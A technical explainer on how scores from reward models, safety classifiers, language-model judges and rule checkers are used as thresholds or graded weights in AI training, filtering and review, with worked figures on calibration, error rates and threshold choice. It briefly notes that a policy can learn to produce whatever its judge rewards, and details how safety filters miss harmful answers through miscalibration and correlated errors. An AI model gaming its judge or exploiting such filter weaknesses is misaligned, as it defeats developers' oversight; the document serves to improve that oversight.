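# Hard gates and soft weights: how automated AI judgments should be used in training and oversight

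## What gates and weights are, and where AI judgments enter a pipeline

An automated judge is a program that scores the output of an AI system. Developers rely on automated judges because there is more output than people can read. Even a small training run can produce more than 70,000 answers, and a popular chatbot writes far more than that in a day. Developers can use the scores to decide what text a model learns from, how much credit an answer earns in training, what a user sees, and which cases a person reviews. For each of these decisions, the developer chooses how the score affects the result.

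Suppose a safety judge gives an answer a 0.62 probability of being harmful. If the developer blocks everything above 0.5, the answer is blocked, just as it would be at 0.97. This use of a judgment is a **gate**, where crossing a threshold alone decides whether an item passes. The developer could instead give the answer 1 − 0.62 = 0.38 points for safety and add them to its points for helpfulness. This is a **weight**, where the judgment counts in proportion to its size, usually alongside other evidence. Under the weight, an answer at 0.97 would earn only 0.03 points for safety. Answers at 0.49 and 0.51 would earn almost the same number of points, although the gate would pass the first and block the second.

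Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, tried both forms with the same judge, a commercial model called Jev that answers one fixed yes/no question about a response and returns a probability. In one set of training runs a response to a harmful request earned one minus its harm probability. In another it earned 1 if the probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Our 0.62 answer would earn 0.38 in the first set and nothing in the second. In yet another set, the researchers looked at how sure the judge was, taking the larger of *p* and 1 − *p* as its confidence, and sent any response below 0.93 to a different model for a verdict. An answer at 0.62 falls well inside that band. Handing an uncertain case to a stronger judge or a person is escalation. (Lee and colleagues use the word "gate" for that confidence threshold, which is a different sense from the one above.)

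### What each kind of judge returns

A **reward model** is a language model with a small extra layer that returns a single number for each answer. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where someone has marked the better one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the standard form, in which the probability that answer *i* beats answer *j* is σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A lead of one point corresponds to a 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead of two points to 88 percent. Because only the difference matters, adding 100 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. A score of 0.62 is therefore uninformative on its own, and a threshold is meaningless until someone has looked at the answers that score near it. Some related models return more absolute judgments. An outcome reward model estimates the probability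 that a solution is correct, and a process reward model grades each step of the reasoning.

A **classifier** sorts items into fixed categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a typical one, which returns an overall yes/no flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm. OpenAI chooses the threshold for the flags, but developers must decide for themselves how to use the scores. Calibration is the separate question of whether, for example, 62 percent of the items with a score of 0.62 belong to the category.

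A **language-model judge** is a general model with written instructions. It returns text, which other software has to turn into a number. NVIDIA's tutorial for NeMo Gym, a toolkit for training environments, shows how this works for a judge that detects needless refusals of safe requests, such as a question about how to kill a Linux process. The judge is instructed to end with one of two labels, complied or refused. The software searches the text for these labels and assigns 1.0 for complied, 0.0 for refused, and 0.5 if it finds neither. A 0.5 therefore means that the software could not find a verdict, not that the judge was half convinced. The example also assigns 0.5 when the call to the judge fails, and the tutorial advises developers of new systems to keep those two cases separate.

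A **rule checker** compares a final answer with a key, runs a program against tests or verifies a formal proof, all without using a model. It normally returns 1 or 0. NVIDIA recommends rule checkers wherever the task allows, because they are faster, cheaper and more stable than a second model. But they can be brittle. For example, a string-matching checker can treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) gives this example in its survey of 58 studies of such errors.

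These types overlap. Qwen3Guard (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*) is a language model that writes out its verdict, but its developers trained it to choose among fixed labels, so in use it behaves like a classifier.

### Where a judgment enters

| Point of entry | As a gate | As a weight |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Keep documents above a cut-off | Repeat better documents more often |
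| Rewarding answers | 1 or 0 | A graded score |
| Filtering live outputs | Show or block | Add the score to other signs of risk |
| Flagging for review | Send every case past a line | Order the queue by score |
| Grading | Pass or fail | A mark, averaged with other marks |

The earliest of these points is before training, when developers choose the data. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the common method for selecting web text, which is to train a classifier to tell a small set of good documents from a large set of ordinary ones, score all the ordinary ones, and keep the top fraction. *Olmo 3* (2025) moved from this gate towards a weight. To draw 250 billion tokens (word pieces) from a pool of a trillion, a plain filter would keep the best quarter. *Olmo 3* reports better results from including several copies of the top 5 percent and filling the remainder with single copies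 of other documents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which follows the same approach, says the classifier must then rank documents reliably over its full range of scores, whereas a filter only needs to separate good documents from bad ones.

Live filtering happens after training, between the model and the user. Review queues usually use the same scores as the filter. OpenAI's guide to its moderation model suggests using the yes/no flag for a first decision and the category scores for logs, routing and human review. It also tells developers to treat the scores as signals and "not as an automatic blocking decision", because an appropriate refusal can trigger the flag by discussing the harm it declines to help with.

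In grading, the judge measures a finished product, such as a student's essay or a trained model. Safety benchmarks often apply a gate to each item and then average the results. A classifier decides for each answer whether an attack succeeded, and the benchmark reports the share of successes. A developer who trained a model against one judge has good reason to grade it with another, because a policy can learn to produce whatever the first judge rewards. The Qwen Team used Qwen3Guard to train a safer chatbot but, for this reason, evaluated its safety with two other models.

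### How a score becomes a reward

The form of the judgment has its least obvious effects in reinforcement learning. The model in training is the **policy**, and the **reward** is the number that training is meant to increase. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people first compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices. The policy then writes new answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. These three steps repeat many times, generally with a penalty to keep the policy from drifting too far from its starting point.

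For questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, developers can skip the human comparisons. The policy writes several answers to a problem, and a rule checker compares each with the answer key and scores it 1 or 0. Training then adjusts the policy as before. This method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Many recent pipelines make that adjustment with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and computes an **advantage** for each one:

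Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. Take four answers to one harmful request, the first of them our 0.62 case:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Reward as a weight (1 − *p*) | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
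| Advantage | −1.10 | −0.76 | 0.45 | 1.42 |
| Reward from a gate at 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The weight pushes the policy about three times as hard towards the fourth answer as towards the third, while the gate treats the two answers the same.

Now suppose all four answers had scored above 0.5. The gate would give four zeros, every advantage would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that the update depends on the spread of rewards inside a group, however many of the answers were wrong. A weight would still produce some spread in such a group. But dividing by the standard deviation rescales any spread to a standard size, so four rewards that differ only in the third decimal place produce advantages about as large as four that range from 0 to 1. If those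 small differences are noise, the policy learns from noise. A gate goes wrong only when a score falls on the wrong side of the threshold, while a weight can also go wrong when scores are in the right order but wrong in size.

*DeepSeekMath* contains an early comparison of gates and weights. One method trained equally on all of the policy's correct answers and ignored the rest. GRPO varied the size of each update with a reward model's score, and it scored higher on two mathematics benchmarks. But GRPO also trained the policy away from bad answers, which the other method did not, so the result is weaker evidence for weights than it appears.

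### Two ways to be wrong, and a trap in the names

A judge makes a **false acceptance** when it passes or rewards a bad item, and a **false rejection** when it stops a good item or leaves it unrewarded. The literature mostly uses "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but their meaning depends on what the judge looks for. An answer checker looks for correct answers, so its false positive is a wrong answer that earns a reward. A content filter looks for harm, so its false positive is a harmless item that it stops.

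The confusion has practical consequences. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier with 33.6 percent false positives on a set of mathematics problems. The verifier was far too lenient, but a reader who works in content moderation would picture an overcautious filter and might loosen it, which would make matters worse.

### Between a gate and a weight

Many real designs fall between a gate and a weight, and a weight becomes more like a gate as its penalty gets steeper. If the reward for an answer with harm probability *p* is 1/(1 + eᵏ⁽ᵖ⁻⁰·⁵⁾), then *k* sets the steepness. With *k* = 4, our 0.62 answer earns 0.38, the same as under the simple weight. With *k* = 20 it earns 0.08, and with *k* = 100 it earns almost nothing. At *k* = 100, the penalty works as a gate except when *p* is very close to 0.5.

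*Olmo 3* gives an example of a selection curve that combines a gate with a weight. The gate discards the worst 40 percent of documents, and the weight sets how many copies of each remaining document to include, rising with quality to seven copies for the best 5 percent.

Caps are another mixture of gate and weight. The Qwen Team wanted a reward for safety that would not teach the policy to refuse everything, so it capped a reward model's helpfulness score for unsafe answers and refusals. An unsafe answer gets its helpfulness score or −10, whichever is lower, and for a refusal the cap is −5. An unsafe answer with a helpfulness score of 3 therefore gets −10, and making it more helpful would not raise its reward. Any other answer keeps its score, so helpfulness still counts in proportion.

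A judge can also have three outcomes. Qwen3Guard labels content as safe, controversial or unsafe. To find the controversial cases, the Qwen Team trained a stricter and a looser version of the classifier and marked the items on which the two disagreed. Controversial content is treated as unsafe in a strict deployment and safe in a loose one. A filter could also hold those cases for a person to review.

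A single pipeline often uses AI judgments as weights during training and as a gate on the finished system's answers. Each judgment in training has a small effect, one among thousands, so it can be a graded score. At the gate, the system has to either show a particular answer or block it. If the same judge is used in both places, any harmful answer that it overlooked in training will also get past the gate. Using a different judge for the gate helps, but less than it would if the two judges' errors were independent. Of 267 harmful responses in a human-labelled test set, Lee and colleagues found 30 that Jev passed with high confidence. Llama-Guard-3, a separate safety classifier, missed 15 of the same 30, whereas independent errors would have produced an overlap of about 3.

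## Measuring a judge's errors of direction and of size

Suppose two answers to the same question have true qualities of 0.8 and 0.6. Judge A scores them 0.95 and 0.55. It has the order right but doubles the gap, which is a **magnitude error**. Judge B scores them 0.60 and 0.70, which puts the worse answer on top. That is a **direction error**. The damage from each depends on how the pipeline uses the scores:

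| | Better answer | Worse answer | Gap as a weight | Gap after a gate at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 | +1 |
| Judge A | 0.95 | 0.55 | +0.40 | +1 |
| Judge B | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 | −1 |

A gate removes errors that don't move a score across the threshold and enlarges the rest to the full difference between credit and no credit. A weight passes on each error at its original size. A gate at 0.65 removes judge A's error but turns judge B's into full credit for the worse answer and none for the better one. Weights keep judge B's reversal at only 0.1, but they also pass on judge A's exaggeration.

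A judge's error rate depends on the gate's threshold. At 0.58, both answers should pass, but judge A rejects the second one even though it ranked the pair correctly. At 0.50, both judges pass both answers, so neither error affects the outcome.

The rule for weights needs a qualification in GRPO, which divides advantages by the spread of the group's scores. If these two answers were the whole group, judge B's gap of 0.1 would become advantages of −1 and +1, the same as under the gate. If the group also included two answers that judge B scored 0.1 and 0.9, the weighted advantages of the original pair would be 0.08 and 0.42. That gap of 0.34 is still in the wrong direction, but it is smaller than the gap of 2 that the gate would produce.

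### Drawing the sample and counting both errors

Measuring a judge's errors starts with a sample of outputs that people have labelled, and the sample should come from the system that the judge will score. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models for a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, some on its own answers and some on answers from an existing dataset. The reward model trained only on the dataset ranked 76 percent of the dataset's pairs correctly, but only 59 percent of pairs that Pythia had written. The one trained only on Pythia's answers ranked 63 percent of the dataset's pairs correctly and 66 percent of Pythia's. A developer who tested both only on the dataset would have chosen the worse judge for Pythia.

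The next step is to apply the intended threshold and count false acceptances as a share of the bad items and false rejections as a share of the good ones. Overall agreement can be high even when the judge is wrong about most items of the rarer kind. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), which tested language-model judges on feedback about incorrect high-school programs, the judges recognized more than 96 percent of valid outputs but less than 25 percent of invalid ones. If nine outputs in ten were valid, a judge with rates of 96 and 25 percent would agree with people 89 percent of the time.

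Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 38.5 percent of 226,000 rejected answers turned out to be correct. This is a different measure from the false rejection rate, which is the share of correct answers that were rejected. Calculating that rate also requires the number of correct answers that passed.

Missing verdicts should be recorded in a separate column from rejections. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested one mathematics checker that returned a verdict on 87.3 percent of correct answers and accepted all of those. Its failures on the rest were all crashes or parsing errors. Counting them as rejections would lead the developer to try to fix the comparison rule, which was working.

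With both rates in hand, a developer can also correct an average score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through a judge that accepts 30 percent of bad answers and rejects 10 percent of good ones. If the true share of good answers is θ, the judge passes a share *p*:

*p* = 0.3 + 0.6θ, so θ = (*p* − 0.3) / 0.6

A system that never gives a good answer scores 30 percent with this judge, and a perfect system scores 90 percent. The score equals the true share of good answers, θ, only when θ is 75 percent.

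The number of labels limits how precise the correction can be. For this judge, Lee, Zeng and colleagues find that about 200 labels bring the 95 percent confidence interval below 10 points when *p* is 0.3, which corresponds to no good answers. When half the answers are good, their variance formula gives an uncertainty of about 9 points either way for 200 labels split evenly between good and bad answers. The correction still works if the mix of good and bad answers changes, provided that the judge's two error rates stay the same. Harder questions or a new style of answer can change those rates, and then the developer needs new labels.

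### Calibration

Error rates describe a judge at one threshold. Calibration describes the numbers themselves, and it matters most for weights, because a weight uses the whole number. To measure it, the developer sorts items into bins by the probability the judge gave them. In each bin, the developer compares the average probability with the share of items that really have the label. The **expected calibration error** averages the gaps, counting each bin by its number of items:

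ECE = Σ (share of items in the bin) × |average probability − observed share|

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reports how well calibrated Jev, the commercial judge from the previous section, was when deciding whether source documents support a claim. The expected calibration error was 0.099 over ten bins. The largest gap was among claims that Jev gave a probability of about 0.05 of being supported, when 29 percent of them were. In a weighted sum, the score for such a claim would be about 0.24 too low on average. This gap would not change the result of a gate at 0.5, because 0.05 and 0.29 both fall below it. But a rule that escalates only uncertain cases would miss these claims, because a score of 0.05 implies 95 percent confidence that a claim is unsupported.

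One answer's lead over another in reward-model score can be converted into a probability that it is the better answer. *WildReward* (2026) fits the two constants in σ(*a* × lead + *b*) on half of a labelled set and tests the result on the other half, where the average gap between confidence and accuracy was under 3 points. For language-model judges, calibration depends on how their confidence is measured. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a calibration error of 0.12 when the judge had to state a probability, against 0.27 when confidence was read from the probabilities of its output tokens. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes such judges as generally overconfident.

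A judge can be well calibrated without being useful. If 60 percent of answers are good, a judge that gives every answer 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell any two answers apart. Conversely, squaring all of a judge's probabilities would ruin its calibration without changing the order of any pair. A developer can fix that calibration error afterwards by mapping the scores back, but no such mapping can fix a wrong order.

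### Errors near the threshold

Most direction errors occur between answers of similar quality. Landesberg had GPT-5 pick the better of two chatbot answers. It was right 66 percent of the time when the true gap in quality was small and 94 percent when it was large. *From Scores to Preferences* (2025) reports the same pattern for reward models that rate speech quality. Even the best model of its type got at least 40 percent of the closest pairs wrong. The judge's own margin often helps predict these errors too. In *CAMEL* (2026), a reward model's mistakes clustered where it barely preferred one verdict to the other.

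This pattern favors soft weights when many answers are close in quality, because reversing two nearly equal answers usually has a small effect. A gate whose threshold falls among those answers gives the same reversals the full effect of a wrong pass or fail. A random sample may contain only a few items near the intended threshold, so it helps to label extra ones there. The developer should then count these items at their true frequency when calculating overall error rates.

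Some reward models, however, make large mistakes with great confidence. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard reward model with one trained on graded preferences such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". The standard model ranked 433 test pairs wrongly, scoring the worse answer 3.8 points higher on average, which amounts to 98 percent confidence under the usual formula. The graded model made 282 errors, with an average lead of 0.5 points. Pairwise accuracy reflects only the number of errors, so it misses the drop in their size. Part of that drop may come from a narrower scale of scores, since the graded training penalizes large thresholds, but errors as large as the standard model's would do real damage if its scores were used as weights.

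### Errors that run one way or cluster

Two judges with the same error rate can steer a policy very differently. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tested this by flipping the same fraction of rewards in two ways. Random flips pushed the policy in unrelated directions on different prompts, so they largely cancelled out. The other flips changed the rewards for the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, which pushed the policy the same way on every prompt. The correlation between their effects was more than 0.04, compared with at most 0.0014 for random flips and 0.008 for the correct rewards. Such small correlations matter because an update adds up the effects of many prompts.

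A developer can look for such patterns by breaking down both error rates by topic, difficulty, length and format. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49 percent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but 0.6 percent of those to the easiest quarter, so an average would describe neither group. Some errors cluster even more narrowly. Xin found a checker that rejected every off-by-one answer below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 up, because it tolerated a relative error of one part in 10,000.

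A judge's scores can also be too high or too low overall. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that process reward models consistently overestimated the chance that a partial solution would succeed, especially for weak models and hard problems. A constant overestimate doesn't affect comparisons between answers to the same prompt, but it lets borderline items pass a fixed gate. An overestimate that grows with difficulty would also distort comparisons between prompts.

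Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated how strongly errors correlate within juries of language-model judges. For juries built from one Qwen3 model, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97, so a majority vote was little better than a single verdict. Juries of MiniMax models had correlations of about 0.7.

### Which way checkers and judges usually err

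Rule checkers for mathematics err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while language-model judges err mostly by accepting incorrect ones. The table gives rates from Gupta and Joshi, except for the last row, which comes from *Beyond Consensus*.

| Judge and task | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Rule checker, competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language-model verifier, same problems | 33.6% | 16.2% |
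| Weak language-model judge, medical criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| The same judge, science criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM), mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Language-model judges, programming feedback | over 75% | under 4% |

On MATH-500, Youden's index (J) is 0.90 for the rule checker and 0.50 for the verifier, and a lower J generally means slower learning.

The split arises because rule checkers can reject a correct answer for its form, while a language model can recognize many forms but may also accept a wrong answer that looks plausible. There are exceptions, so the type of judge does not fully determine the direction of its errors. AceMath-7B-RM errs mostly by rejecting correct answers, even though it is a model. Unit tests, which are rules, often accept wrong programs because they try only some of the possible inputs.

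Language-model judges also differ in which type of error they make more often. *UDHRBench* (2026) used four of them to find human-rights violations in model responses. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses. Fanar's ratio of missed violations to wrongly flagged responses was between fourteen and twenty to one without worked examples in the prompt, and about five to one with them. ChatGPT flagged acceptable responses more often than it missed violations. A developer who swapped one of these judges for another could therefore reverse the main type of error without changing the threshold.

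Even the settings of a single checker matter. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning, so every rejection was an error. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the rewrites. Two of the four were the same program, set to read either typeset formulas or plain expressions, and they disagreed on 49.9 percent of the items. Whitespace and punctuation, sometimes just an added full stop, caused 93 percent of the failures in the typeset version. Real models produce these variations less often than the test did, so the figures show how brittle a checker is, not how often it fails in training. Fixing this brittleness also takes little work compared with building a better judge.

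### Why the most accurate reward model may not train the best policy

Benchmarks for reward models usually report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. This measures only direction. Judge A gets full marks on the pair at the start of this section, and so would a hypothetical judge that scored the two answers 0.701 and 0.700. But a policy learns from the gaps between scores, and that hypothetical judge provides a gap of only 0.001.

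Razin and colleagues tested the effect of gap size. They took the ground-truth scores, which came from another reward model rather than from people, and shrank the gaps between answers while keeping the order. This produced a reward model with 100 percent accuracy but low **reward variance**, meaning that it gave similar scores to the answers the policy was likely to write. Pythia's true reward rose considerably more slowly under this model than under reward models that ranked only 59 to 66 percent of its answer pairs correctly. They trained with RLOO, which, unlike GRPO, does not rescale each group's rewards by their spread.

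Across the six reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the training prompts. Accuracy on Pythia's own answers had a correlation of −0.28 with that gain, and a combination of variance and accuracy had the highest, at 0.94. Six models are too few for precise figures, and the negative correlation is partly due to the artificial perfect ranker. High variance also mainly helps the true reward rise faster. In longer runs, the less accurate reward models stopped helping sooner, and some could make the true reward fall.

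Pairwise accuracy also treats all wrong rankings as equally bad. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some are harmless. Training will generally not make a bad answer more likely if its score is below the policy's current average, even if it scores higher than a better answer. Underrating a mediocre answer can even help, because it stops the policy from settling on that answer. The researchers built a version of accuracy that ignores rankings in which every worse answer scores below the average, and tested it with 13 reward models and four policies. It usually predicted training gains better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

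Other evidence supports this. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight strong reward models with benchmark scores from 55.5 to 68.5. The policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. With the stronger of its two judges, ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. The researchers checked accuracy in four tests on medical and science questions, and the ratings were less accurate than the verdicts in all four. But the ratings produced fewer ties, so more groups of answers gave the policy something to learn from.

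Benchmarks predict better when they resemble the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10 percent of the variation in the results, while accuracy on a benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60 percent. The type of comparison also matters. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores correlated with true quality at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation came from recognizing which prompts tended to get good answers, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. Picking the highest-scored of the four answers captured 21 percent of the possible improvement over a random choice. GRPO also compares answers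 to the same prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is the relevant one there.

Large differences in accuracy still matter. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, training with judges that were at most 81 percent accurate made the policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it. Among judges accurate enough to help, the best choice depends partly on the policy. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with the same four public reward models, and no single reward model was best for all of them. A short training run with the actual policy, graded by people or by a different judge, is therefore a better way to choose between two good reward models than comparing their leaderboard ranks.

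## Setting a threshold and deciding whether to have one

Suppose a filter receives an answer that has a 10 percent probability of being harmful, and assume for now that this probability is right. Let *A* be the cost of a false acceptance and *R* the cost of a false rejection, each compared with making the right decision about the same answer. Passing an answer with harm probability *p* has an expected cost of *pA*, and stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*R*. The filter should therefore stop the answer when

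*pA* > (1 − *p*)*R*, which means *p* > *R* / (*R* + *A*)

If a missed harm costs 50 times as much as a false stop, the threshold is 1/51, or about 0.02. If the two mistakes cost the same, it is 0.5. With *R* set to 1, the costs are:

| Probability of harm | Cost of stopping | Cost of passing, *A* = 50 | Cost of passing, *A* = 1 | Decision, *A* = 50 | Decision, *A* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 | Pass | Pass |
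| 0.10 | 0.90 | 5.00 | 0.10 | Stop | Pass |
| 0.62 | 0.38 | 31.00 | 0.62 | Stop | Stop |

At 50 to 1, the filter stops the 10 percent answer even though it is probably harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this threshold and gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other, so a developer doesn't have to measure either in absolute terms. The developer can easily check the ratio by considering answers that score right at the threshold of 0.02, where the filter stops 50 harmless answers for every harmful one. A developer who finds that unacceptable doesn't really think that missing a harmful answer is 50 times as bad as stopping a harmless one.

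The ratio can also vary from item to item. In Elkan's card example, refusing a payment gains $20 if it is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is legitimate. Approving it loses the whole amount if it is fraudulent and earns 2 percent if it is legitimate. Refusing is therefore the better choice when the probability of fraud is above 0.40 for a $10 payment, 0.15 for $100 and 0.04 for $1,000. For the same reason, a filter might use a lower threshold for questions about pathogens than for insults.

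Developers often choose a threshold by maximizing F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the judge flags. This choice also implies how much worse a missed harm is than a false stop. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tested the Jev judge as a detector of alignment failures, notes that the F1-maximizing threshold for a calibrated score is half the highest F1 the score can reach. If that F1 is 0.84, the threshold is 0.42, which is right only if a missed harm is about 1.4 times as bad as a false stop.

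### When the probabilities are wrong

Miscalibration does more damage at some thresholds than at others. Suppose an overconfident judge squares the true odds. An answer with a 0.10 probability of harm has odds of 1 to 9, so the judge outputs odds of 1 to 81, or a probability of 0.012. If passing a harmful answer and stopping a harmless one are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and the error makes no difference, because squaring the odds never moves a score across 0.5. If passing a harmful answer has a loss of 50 and stopping a harmless one has a loss of 1, the threshold is about 0.02. The answer now passes, with an expected loss of 5 instead of the 0.9 from stopping it. The judge outputs 0.02 only when the true probability is about 0.12, so the filter wrongly passes answers with a true risk between 2 and 12 percent. With an underconfident judge that outputs the square root of the odds, the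 same filter would stop any answer with a true risk above about 1 in 2,500.

A change in how common harmful answers are can shift every score in the same direction, which also affects a threshold of 0.5. Suppose a judge is calibrated on a test set where half the answers are harmful, and it scores one answer 0.62. In deployment, only one answer in 100 is harmful. Elkan's correction multiplies the odds by the new base-rate odds divided by the old ones, here 1/99, which lowers the score to 0.016. Both filters would stop the answer at 0.62 but not at 0.016. The correction assumes that harmful and harmless answers in deployment each resemble their counterparts in the test set. *Just Ask Jev* tried an automatic version that estimates the new base rate from unlabelled scores, which lowered the detector's F1.

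Real filters have large calibration errors. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models, which are language models trained to flag harmful requests and answers. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4 percent for requests and 11.4 percent for answers, and several models gave most of their verdicts with more than 90 percent confidence. On requests written to defeat safety training, one guard had an F1 of 92.8 percent but a calibration error of 34.9 percent. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the newer Qwen3Guard also classifies well but is often confident when wrong. Guards like these can perform badly at a threshold of 0.02 even if they work well at their default threshold.

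If a judge ranks items well but its probabilities are inaccurate, Elkan recommends finding the threshold by experiment. The developer labels a sample, adds up the errors at each possible threshold, weighted by how bad each error is, and picks the threshold with the lowest total. In *Just Ask Jev*, the median F1 across benchmarks was 0.706 at a threshold of 0.5, 0.793 with a threshold fitted on ten labels, and 0.822 with one fitted by cross-validation. Most of the gain came from benchmarks whose labels had not been validated, so it may not generalize. Ten labels would also be far too few for a threshold of 0.02. Where only one item in 50 is harmful, a developer has to label about 500 items to find ten harmful ones.

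Some judges produce scores that leave almost no room to adjust a threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8 percent of the scores from a guard that reasons before its verdict were at zero or one. When the researchers limited false rejections to 1 percent, the guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content. A guard that gave only a label had a calibration error of 4.3 percent, which a simple rescaling cut to 1.5 percent. Rescaling may stop working if the inputs change. *UniGuard* (2026) found that an uncalibrated guard's confidence varied between kinds of interface, and that training the guard for calibration helped a single threshold transfer.

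### What a pass or fail throws away

Medical statisticians have studied for decades how much information thresholds discard, because researchers often turn measurements such as blood pressure into "high" and "low". Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, report that splitting a measurement at its median reduces statistical power as much as discarding a third of the data. The loss grows as the cut moves away from the middle. For normally distributed scores, a median split keeps 64 percent of the information in a linear relationship, while a cut that separates the top 2 percent keeps only about 12 percent.

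The same loss occurs with AI judges. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to estimate preference rates from 9,999 pairs of chatbot answers. The typical error was 0.004 when they used continuous scores calibrated on a labelled sample. When they converted the same scores to pass/fail at the best threshold and corrected for the judge's error rates, the typical error was 0.061 and the confidence intervals were nine times as wide. But the pass/fail estimate was more robust when the labelled sample had a different balance of wins and losses from the test data. Its average bias stayed below 0.007, while the continuous estimate was off by as much as 0.14.

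Reducing a score to pass or fail loses nothing useful if the score is only used for a yes/no action. Whether a filter shows or blocks an answer, for example, depends only on which side of the threshold the answer's calibrated probability falls. The lost information matters when a later step uses the pass or fail as evidence. Suppose one answer in ten is harmful, and two calibrated judges with independent errors each give an answer a 0.4 probability of harm. Each judge raises the odds of harm from 1:9 to 2:3, a factor of six. Together they raise the odds by a factor of 36, to 4:1, so the answer is 80 percent likely to be harmful. Yet two separate gates at 0.5 would both pass it. A pipeline should therefore keep the scores and apply a threshold only when it has to act.

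### Limits and prices

So far we have treated the item being judged as fixed and asked only whether to stop it. But in training, the policy changes in response to the rule. Economists have studied a similar problem in pollution control, where a regulator can cap or tax a factory's emissions but doesn't know how much cutting them would cost the factory. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman worked out when each approach does better.

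Under a cap, the regulator controls the amount of pollution but not the cost of meeting the cap. Under a tax, the factory cuts emissions until the next cut would cost more than the tax, so the cost per unit is under control but the amount is not. Let *h* be how steeply the harm from each extra unit rises, *c* how steeply the cost of each extra cut rises, and σ² the variance of the regulator's error about that cost. The expected advantage of the tax is approximately

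σ²(*c* − *h*) / 2*c*²

With σ² = 1, *c* = 2 and *h* = 1, the tax is better by 0.125. With *c* = 1 and *h* = 4, the cap is better by 1.5. A cap suits a pollutant that is tolerable up to a point and disastrous beyond it. If cuts soon become very expensive, a tax is better, because a cap set slightly too low would be wasteful. A cap is also better when the cost of each further cut barely rises, because a small error in the tax then produces a large error in emissions. Weitzman concluded that a tax can go badly wrong in more situations than a cap can. A tax does better when there are many factories with unrelated costs, because the ones that can cut cheaply do most of the cutting.

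A gate resembles a cap on a factory's pollution, and a weight resembles a tax on it. The policy takes the place of the factory, and it gives up helpfulness to reduce harm. If a little more detail turns a harmless chemistry answer into a usable recipe, the argument supports a gate. If harm rises gradually but caution ruins some answers and barely affects others, the argument supports a weight, which makes the policy more cautious where caution reduces helpfulness least.

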